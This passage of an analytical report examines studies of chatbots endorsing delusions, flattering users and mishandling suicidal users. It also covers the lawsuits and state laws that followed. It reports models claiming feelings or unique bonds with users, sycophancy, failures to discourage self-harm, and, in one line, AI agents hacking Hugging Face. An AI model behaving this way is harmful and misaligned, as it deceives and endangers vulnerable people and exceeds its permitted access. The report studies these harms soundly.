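The rates are so high because the researchers picked conversations for each column that were clear examples of that behaviour. Across the four behaviours they class as delusional, the rate fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed delusions. Most of its remaining delusional behaviour was mystical talk of awakening and consciousness, which appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the conversations chosen for that theme. In one serious failure, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, and GPT-5.4 answered that this might be "the most important thing anyone has said to me". The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense.

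Some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's newer Flash-Lite model also endorsed them more often than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic or platonic attachment, or claimed a unique bond, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference.

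The test's sycophancy scores need to be read with more caution than its delusion scores. One reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety counted fully as sycophancy, though most people would call it kind. A model could therefore lower its sycophancy score by withholding deserved praise.

### How far to trust the judge

In the group's earlier work, a judge built on Google's Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of messages. GPT-5.1, the judge in *DelusionEval*, reached 79.8% on the behaviours in this test. The effect of errors in about a fifth of verdicts depends on whether the judge wrongly flags harmless replies or misses harmful ones. If it had wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless replies, the measured rate could not be much below 20%. It flagged 1.2% of GPT-5.4's replies as endorsing a delusion, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.2% of the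 harmless ones.

For that behaviour, most of the judge's mistakes are probably missed cases, because the researchers chose cutoffs that would keep false alarms rare. The true rates are therefore likely to be somewhat higher than the published ones. But the judge's errors can't explain a fall from 36.7% to 1.2% unless it misses bad replies much more often when a newer model writes them. That is possible, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company.

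In the top row of the table, GPT-4o behaves much better than in the original transcripts, even though it wrote most of those replies too. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen conversations with bad replies. They also reran a version from November 2024, while some users may have talked to later ones, including the flattering update of April 2025. And the test left out the instructions and memories that ChatGPT gave the original model. The real product may therefore have been worse than the GPT-4o in the table, in which case the improvement since then is larger than the table shows.

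Failures also became more common in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 messages added, even after they accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The exact size of the self-harm increase is uncertain because only conversations with 350 earlier messages could contribute to the higher figure, and the self-harm examples come from six people. Eugene Torres's transcript was far longer than anything in the test.

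OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. Its main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers removed any one of the 18 users from the analysis.

### Conversations that start afresh

A model that is given GPT-4o's earlier replies might not have let the conversation get that far itself. In *Lost in Delusion*, published in May 2026, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues had each model write all of its own replies. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases, and another language model played these users in 16-turn conversations. The user begins cheerfully, grows more distressed and in the last four turns mentions self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. Each user appears in two versions, one distressed and deluded and the other only distressed, so that comparing them shows the effect of the delusion.

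Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53 to 61%. Without the delusion, all six models stayed below 6%. Haiku did better here than in *DelusionEval*, which fits the idea that a model does best when it never accepts a false premise, although the two tests measure endorsement differently.

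The weaker models usually detected the user's distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to rate that distress during the final turns, they rated it as at least moderate almost as often with the delusion as without. One model, OLMo 3 7B, directed users to help in 37.2% of its final replies to distressed users, but in only 8.3% when the user was also deluded. If a man says that hurting himself is a spiritual duty, such a model may detect his distress and still discuss the duty as if it were real.

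Telling the model to assess the user's distress before answering did not reduce its agreement with delusions, but telling it to check for delusions and then plan its response did. Even with that check, OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who had no delusions. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on one of these models can't rely on a better prompt, and OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT doesn't help that company's users.

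The simulated users held only three kinds of belief: that an AI was sentient, that they depended on it emotionally, or that they had a spiritual mission. None had persecutory delusions or month-long conversations like those in real cases.

### The app and the programming interface

Most researchers test chatbots through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive its replies, while the public uses an app. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treats the two as separate systems in its audits because the app can add instructions, filters and other protections to the same model.

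*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, April 2026) measured the difference. In October 2025, the team, based mainly at Princeton, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience, and tried each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API. A language model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into the app by hand. Two people graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion, and rated their strength from 1 to 3.

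In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour as it did in the app, and it referred users to outside help only a fortieth as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API. A researcher who tested only through the API would therefore have exaggerated how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in the product people used.

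GPT-5 in the app still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and pushed back less often than it flattered. Its mentions of outside help improved more in timing than in number. GPT-4o mentioned outside help most around the fourth turn and progressively less after that, while GPT-5 mentioned it more as the user got worse. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, without any break in the chat. GPT-5 responded positively to each step. A grader would give it credit for referring the user to help, although a person might have wondered whether any of this was happening.

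Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with mid-August 2025 tests of the same GPT-5 endpoint, using the same 14 openings. In August the endpoint showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the proportions had reversed, though the endpoint's name had not changed. On 3 October OpenAI updated how ChatGPT's default model responds to people in distress, which may be the reason, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

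With 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel, only large differences are reliable. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours, but the main findings held with either grader. The researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory, which they suspect contributes to delusions in real use.

### When GPT-5 looked worse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5 in October 2025. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). The group judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*).

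The gap is less decisive than the headlines suggest. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful reply, and each reply were independent, a difference of 11 or more harmful replies would occur by chance about 15% of the time. OpenAI objected that the group had used the API rather than ChatGPT, and before the October update.

The group also measured a different harm. Its prompts mostly test whether a chatbot supplies dangerous information, while the Princeton conversations test whether it goes along with a false belief, so a model can get better at one and worse at the other. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the group blamed GPT-5's safe-completion training. A partial answer may be kinder to someone in distress than a refusal, but it contains more that can be dangerous.

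Later tests give the group's concern some support. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put 30 of the group's prompts to three OpenAI models through the API, 100 times each. GPT-4o, used as the judge, found harmful content in 20.3% of GPT-5's replies, 52.0% of GPT-5.1's and 42.7% of GPT-5.2's. But all three models gave safe replies every time on an older published test made up of requests for plainly dangerous help with suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. That test has become too easy to distinguish between current models.

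Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells a mental health chatbot called Ash. Ash gave harmful replies to only 6.2% of the same prompts. In another test, it directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk questions, such as how many people die by suicide each year, so part of its good score may come from avoiding direct answers. Slingshot did publish enough detail to reveal this weakness.

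### Twenty thousand real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues also sampled Ash's conversations with real users, 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share them. They used a language model to search for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it flagged 800 conversations. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 344, found real signs of risk in 80, and confirmed that Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those. The remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

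The researchers divide 3 by 800 and report a failure rate of 0.38%. But those 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk. That leaves at most 536 conversations with real risk, so the rate is at least 0.56%. That is still low, but it is a lower bound, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody read the 19,200 conversations the software hadn't flagged. All three failures came from September, when a flag in one of four automated passes was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. In December the researchers required flags in three passes, so subtler cases were less likely to reach the psychologists.

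The audit is encouraging evidence that a product with a specially trained model and a separate classifier can reliably offer crisis resources, but it did not cover delusions.

### The newest products

The most recent detailed comparison of finished products comes from Singapore. Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for the country's media and technology regulator, published *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* in October 2026. Between May and July, they tested the public versions of four general-purpose chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. A language model played six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Each of the 960 conversations had 20 turns.

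GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including validating harmful beliefs and discouraging contact with other people. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 instances per conversation and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which averaged 12.0. The companion apps ranged from 12.0 to 17.4. When users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps became much more likely to glorify it or help them towards it.

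Even the two best chatbots showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgements, which is plausible given the low averages. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not how the judge model applied them to the conversations, and only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care". The large gap between Claude and Replika is therefore much more trustworthy than the small one between Claude and GPT-5.5, especially since OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and the judge model.

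*K-Bench* (2026), published in September, found a similar divide between leading models, which assessed several kinds of risk consistently, and weaker ones, which often failed to explore whether the user was in danger. Independent results for GPT-6 Astra and other models released since September are hard to find. Outside testers started publishing results on GPT-5.5 when it was about to be replaced, so the public has only the developers' own claims about the newest models.

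### Whether people are better off

In September 2026, Morrin and colleagues published an analysis of 185 cases gathered by the Human Line Project. They could date the start of the harm in 86 cases, and most of those began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August. This timing is consistent with GPT-4o having harmed more people than GPT-5, but does not prove it.

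The same pattern would also appear if nothing had changed, because people take time to realise that something has gone wrong and the form was open only from August 2025 to early February 2026. Suppose that 20 people came to harm every month, and that a quarter of them filled in the form within two months, half within four and all within eight. By early February the group would have 20 reports of harm that began in early June, 10 from early October and only 5 from early December. The harm would seem to have fallen by three quarters although it had stayed constant. News coverage in the summer of 2025 may also have prompted people to come forward then.

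The reports are just as ambiguous about individual cases. The raters found clear delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have played no part in the delusion, or the person may not have thought to mention what it wrote. Trained raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion (kappa = 0.52).

Earlier illness also makes the reports harder to interpret. About a third mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives did not ask about one. Among people who reported their own experience, 55% mentioned one. Some of them might have relapsed even without a chatbot. Others may have been well until a chatbot began agreeing with them, and their earlier illness would have made them more vulnerable to harm.

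Clinical studies are scarce. The chat-log study by Moore and colleagues cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. These notes are better evidence than an online form because a clinician has examined the patient, but psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots, and they see only people who reach care. The same paper cites a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence that one specialised product helps more than no treatment, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT harms people who are becoming psychotic.

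### Why cause is hard to show

A transcript can show that a chatbot agreed with a user, but not what would have happened if it had disagreed or if the user had spent the time on an internet forum instead. For example, a man who has stopped sleeping and feels that he has a special mission might talk to a chatbot all night and be in hospital a week later. The chatbot may have kept him awake and reinforced the idea. He may also have talked all night because he was already becoming manic, or a breakup may have started both the mania and the all-night conversation.

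Many such cases are also certain to be coincidental. Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that would be 240,000 people a year, many of whom would have discussed their delusions with it. If ChatGPT raised everyone's risk by 5%, it would cause another 12,000 cases a year. That would be serious harm, but a psychiatrist who saw one of the 252,000 patients could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the psychosis.

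Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments on approval and Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spirals provide stronger evidence for parts of the causal chain. These results make it quite likely that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions. They don't establish how many people this has happened to, or whether a person with no vulnerability could become psychotic this way.

Better replies are a reason to expect less harm, but harm may not fall as much as the rate of bad replies. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vulnerable users, 900 have short chats and 100 talk to the chatbot for weeks. An update cuts the rate of bad replies from 50% to 5% in the short chats, but only from 60% to 40% in the long ones. A test that samples one reply per user would show the overall rate falling from 51% to 8.5%, a drop of more than 80%. If serious harm happens only to the 100 heavy users,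 and in proportion to the bad replies they receive, it would fall by just a third. This concern is more than theoretical, because GPT-5.4 was found to get worse as conversations grow.

People can also switch chatbots. If some of the 100 found the updated model cold and moved to a companion app, they might end up worse off even if both products had stayed the same or improved. Total harm also depends on the number of users, and ChatGPT had about 900 million a week by February 2026. The total would fall only if the rate of harm per person fell faster than the number of users grew.

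The clearest evidence of how chatbots affect users would come from randomly assigning similar people to different models and following them for months. Assigning people to a chatbot known to encourage delusions would be unethical, but developers already run A/B tests of new models that they hope are better. They could ask volunteers from both groups about sleep, relationships and hospital stays.

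Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a serious episode each year with the old model, and the new one prevents 30% of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1.5 million people in each group for a year. A university could not recruit that many. OpenAI could run the study with less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users, though it would have to keep both models running for the whole year.

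## What laws and lawsuits have changed so far

Chatbot makers have changed their products several times soon after being sued or questioned by a regulator, as supporters of outside pressure would expect. It is hard to tell how much the law contributed to these changes, because over the same months journalists published investigations, newer models replaced older ones, and companies finished safety work they had already begun.

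### The Garcia case and Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 as a result of long, intimate conversations with these chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected a free-speech defence based on the First Amendment.

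Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the companies were also settling with families in other states, and that they did not disclose the terms or admit liability in the filings. So no jury decided whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death. Because the terms are secret, other developers can't tell how much a similar case might cost them, which weakens the settlement as a warning.

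On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the decision partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in these chats. This statement is the best evidence so far that legal pressure changed a widely used chatbot, although a company facing lawsuits may find it safer to credit regulators than plaintiffs.

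Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the change a "good first step" but said Character.AI had not explained how it would check ages. She also worried about teenagers suddenly losing characters they had become attached to, and pointed out that adults still had the features that encourage attachment. In a complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that minors lost only one feature and alleges that a new one, called Stories, lets them set up explicit and romantic scenes between chatbots.

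Character.AI entered bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Harrison Dupré adds that it had struggled to earn revenue. The bankruptcy shows a limit of liability, since a company running out of money has little more to lose from a large verdict. A bankruptcy filing also generally pauses private lawsuits while the court sorts out the company's debts, and injured users may then have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left.

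### The Raine case and the suits that followed

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI had the technology for a safeguard but lacked a strong enough reason to use it.

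OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. His history matters to the question of cause more than the number of referrals does, since ChatGPT offered Alexander Taylor crisis resources too.

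More families sued. Fortune (2025) describes seven suits filed on one day that November on behalf of six adults and one teenager, alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions. These suits matter most for adults like Eugene Torres, who get little from the new state laws but can still sue for negligence.

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Raines opposed this. The order (Superior Court of California, 2026) paused the cases until they had a trial judge. By late July there were about two dozen cases, and Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was then just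 starting to plan litigation that could last years.

The plaintiffs mainly target GPT-4o, which they call a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks after the January order. A verdict will come too late to change GPT-4o, but it could still compensate families and raise the expected cost of releasing another flattering model.

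### Ten states and a federal agency

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own courts. The eight states had coordinated their complaints and prepared them with the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in them in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and fails to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people into using it more.

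OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for young users that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

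The eight states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They have reason to think such suits can succeed, because Meta settled similar claims by nearly every state in August 2026. It agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, perhaps because it feared losing users to rivals without them.

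Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion. Its complaint is the first of these to cover the company's newest protections for teenagers in any depth. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's allegations that users can easily bypass these protections and that ChatGPT did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no particular incident in Oregon had prompted it.

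These ten states relied mainly on older consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses from deceiving customers. None had a companion chatbot law in force when it sued. Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed laws that start in 2027, and the other six were not among the twelve states that had passed one by September. An attorney general therefore doesn't have to wait for a chatbot law to sue a chatbot maker.

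However, a developer sued for deception can narrow the gap between its claims and its product by claiming less, rather than by making the product safer. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If voluntary disclosures become evidence in court, a cautious company may publish fewer of them, including test results showing that a new model has become worse.

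In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI, how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a newer investigation, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

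### What followed each legal event

| Date | Legal event | What developers did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google | October 2025: Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| 2025 | Illinois banned AI therapy | By 1 October 2025: Ash blocked users in Illinois, and Earkick stopped using therapy terms |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sued OpenAI | Same day: OpenAI described planned safeguards. September: it added parental controls. 3 October: it updated GPT-5 for users in distress |
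| September 2025 | The FTC questioned seven companies | October 2025: Character.AI made its announcement, and Meta had announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | 12 November: OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5 on its tests of mental health and emotional reliance |
| 30 January 2026 | A judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI | 3 March: OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature |
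| June 2026 | Florida sued OpenAI | 18 August: OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sued OpenAI | OpenAI pointed to its existing protections and promised more |

Most of the responses changed who could use a chatbot or who else would learn of a problem. These are the easiest changes to show to a parent, a reporter or a judge. Only the October 2025 update clearly improved the model's replies, and the next model, GPT-5.1, lost some of that improvement. GPT-5.1 came out six days after seven new plaintiffs sued, so OpenAI must have built it before then, and their suits did not cause the decline. But the Raines' August lawsuit had not prevented it either.

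OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the new version as continuing earlier work on parental controls and age prediction. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the company's head of youth and families conceded on launch day that "our safety work is never done".

The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, describes a version that does not discuss suicide at all. If the product behaved that way, it would resemble the filter that Jess Miers and Ray Yeh expect liability to produce. Oregon's complaint suggests the opposite failure, in which a teenager brings up suicide and no parent hears about it. Test conversations with the teen version could show which failure is more common.

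### Why the order of events doesn't settle the cause

The law firm Morrison Foerster suspected that Character.AI had acted for legal reasons because it announced its change "shortly after a lawsuit" over a teenager's suicide. The suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is weak evidence for it because Garcia had sued a year earlier. In the two months before the announcement, the FTC had opened its inquiry and California's governor had signed SB 243. Reporters had also found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with more than 3,000 logged conversations. Any or all of these could have prompted the decision.

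Some changes were under way before the legal events that seem to have prompted them. OpenAI says GPT-5 already gave fewer undesired responses in mental health emergencies when it launched on 7 August 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. Pinkston (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Mental Health Safeguards Amid Consolidated California Lawsuits*, links the trusted contact feature to the coordination of the cases in January, but OpenAI had said in 2025 that it was considering such a feature. OpenAI also announced the removal of GPT-4o the day before the judge's order, and gave low use as a reason.

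Frequent lawsuits also make coincidences likely. OpenAI faced eight of the legal events described here between late August 2025 and mid-November 2026, or roughly one every two months. If such events come at random at that rate, the probability that at least one occurs in the two months before any given announcement is

P = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Even if OpenAI had ignored the courts completely, nearly two thirds of its safety announcements would still have looked like responses to a recent legal event.

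Anthropic offers a rough comparison because none of these private or state suits was against it. Its models also improved at handling suicide and self-harm between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while OpenAI was retraining GPT-5. Research progress and public attention could explain both companies' improvements. But the Raine case could also have influenced Anthropic, since the threat of liability can influence companies that haven't been sued.

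How much a developer loses by making a change is a better clue than timing to whether legal pressure caused it. A developer loses little by adding a break reminder, so it might do so for many reasons. Character.AI gave up the main thing its teenage users came for when it closed open-ended chat to minors, and it named regulators among its reasons. Legal pressure probably caused that change. It may well have hastened OpenAI's parental controls, which arrived the month after a family sued over a teenager's death. There is much less evidence that legal pressure improved the way models answer people in distress.

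### What would show that a law worked

The usual way to test a state law is to compare what happens in that state with what happens in a state without one. Suppose researchers pose as suicidal users of a companion app in New York and Ohio, before and after New York's law takes effect, and count how often the app offers a crisis line. The estimated effect is

effect = (New York after − New York before) − (Ohio after − Ohio before)

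If the rate rose from 60% to 85% in New York and from 60% to 75% in Ohio, the estimate would be 10 percentage points. The rise in Ohio represents what would have happened in New York anyway.

This method can fail for chatbots because a company can easily change its product everywhere at once. If the app's maker responded to New York's law with a better crisis protocol for the whole country, the rate might rise to 85% in both states. The estimated effect would then be zero, even though the law had caused the entire improvement. Comparing states works best for changes that a company makes only where it has to, such as a reminder every three hours. For retraining, comparing companies that a law covers with similar ones that it exempts would be more useful.

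Auditors could test compliance without access to company records. In New York, an auditor could keep a chat open for seven hours, check that the notices appear on time, and then mention suicidal thoughts to see whether the chatbot refers the user to a crisis service. These tests would not measure whether users are better off.

Internal documents could show whether the Raines' suit led OpenAI to introduce parental controls. Plans from July 2025 that already scheduled the controls for September would rule that out, while a first mention in a memo written the day after the suit would mean it probably did. Plaintiffs can demand such documents during discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and the coordinated cases against OpenAI are to share some of that work. A settlement usually ends discovery, so agreements that compensate families quickly may also keep the public from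 learning why a company acted.

The documents would also help show whether legal pressure has influenced the people who train the models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from employees that OpenAI had released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own team's objections. Similar testimony could show whether such objections carry more weight now that a jury may read them.

### The therapy app that left Illinois

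The clearest response to any of these laws came from Slingshot AI, which made its mental health chatbot, Ash, unavailable in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy. According to Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, the company used a message in the app to blame "misguided legislation", urge users to email their legislators, and complain that the law left general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot AI blocked Ash only where a ban applied and gave the ban as its reason, so there is little doubt that the law caused the withdrawal.

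Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois and changed how it described the app. The company had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, but adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. In September 2025 it replaced "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website with "chatbot for self care". Users may have noticed no difference when talking to the chatbot. Chief executive Karin Andrea Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy" and said that the app was not diagnosing anyone and was never designed to prevent suicide.

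The two companies illustrate a weakness in a ban that depends on what counts as therapy. The app that had presented itself as a treatment left, while one that could plausibly call itself something else stayed. Nicholas Jacobson objected that Illinois also gave developers no clear way to prove that a product was safe and effective, so even a careful company had no way to return.

Illinois officials might see Ash's departure as an intended effect of the law. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's professional regulator, said the aim was to ensure that only licensed therapists provide therapy, which he said requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, responded to the argument that chatbots make up for a shortage of therapists by saying that not everyone who feels sad needs one, and that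 offering a bot to people with serious problems was "such a privileged position". Regulators and supporters of the laws also said they were open to changes.

Their answer is stronger if people who lose Ash find a therapist or a friend, and weaker if they turn to ChatGPT. Stamatis and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. On the same 30 dangerous prompts, Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time and GPT-5 20.3%. If a share x of Ash's risky conversations moved to GPT-5 and the rest stopped, harmful replies would increase when

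x × 20.3% > 6.2%, or x > 31%

By this measure, the ban would do more harm than good if at least about a third of those conversations moved. That threshold is uncertain because Slingshot employees ran most of the comparison, and Ash may have scored well partly by avoiding direct answers. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of either chatbot. Surveying former Ash users in Illinois could show what they turned to instead.

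### Reminders, age checks and bans for minors

The notices that all twelve companion laws require may also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders could hurt isolated people who rely on a chatbot for support. Such users often already know that it is a machine. For a widower who talks to ChatGPT because nobody else is awake, a notice that no person is listening could make him feel lonelier.

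California's legislature avoided much of this problem for adults by requiring a notice only where a reasonable person might be misled. Notices are also easier to justify for people whose chatbot has claimed to be conscious, as chatbots often did in the logs Moore and colleagues studied. It is unclear whether a reminder every three hours helps those people or merely annoys them, but a comparison between states could answer that. From 2027, Colorado will require the reminders for adults while Oregon sets no interval, so a company may have reason to show them only in Colorado.

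In a report published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Ambrose agrees that child suicides and violence have created a clear need for effective regulation, but argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media. Ambrose objects that checking everyone's age makes adults hand over personal information, and that banning chatbots for all minors takes away homework help along with the danger.

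Ambrose would instead have Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". Parents could turn it on when setting up a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it was on. This would spare adults from proving their age and chatbot makers from collecting more documents. But the flag is optional, so like ChatGPT's parental controls, it would miss children whose parents never turn it on. Apps would also treat a teenager using an adult's old phone as an adult.

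Lawmakers have addressed some of these objections. New York's October law requires age checks but also makes operators offer a more private method. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, he shared the worry that a strict rule could become a total ban for minors. In April 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but approves of its reliance on parents.

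Ambrose also advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". New York's ban on flattering minors is vague, and a law that punished every compliment would make chatbots worse. But Cheng and colleagues found in randomised experiments that an approving chatbot made people less willing to make up after a quarrel, so sycophancy is at least partly to blame. A parent's time limit would shorten conversations with a flattering chatbot without making its replies more honest.

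## Rules that stay valid when the model changes

A law could limit how often a chatbot flatters or misleads people and let the developer decide how to meet the limit. Outsiders would check whether the chatbot meets it. The same limit would apply to GPT-5 and GPT-6 without anyone rewriting it.

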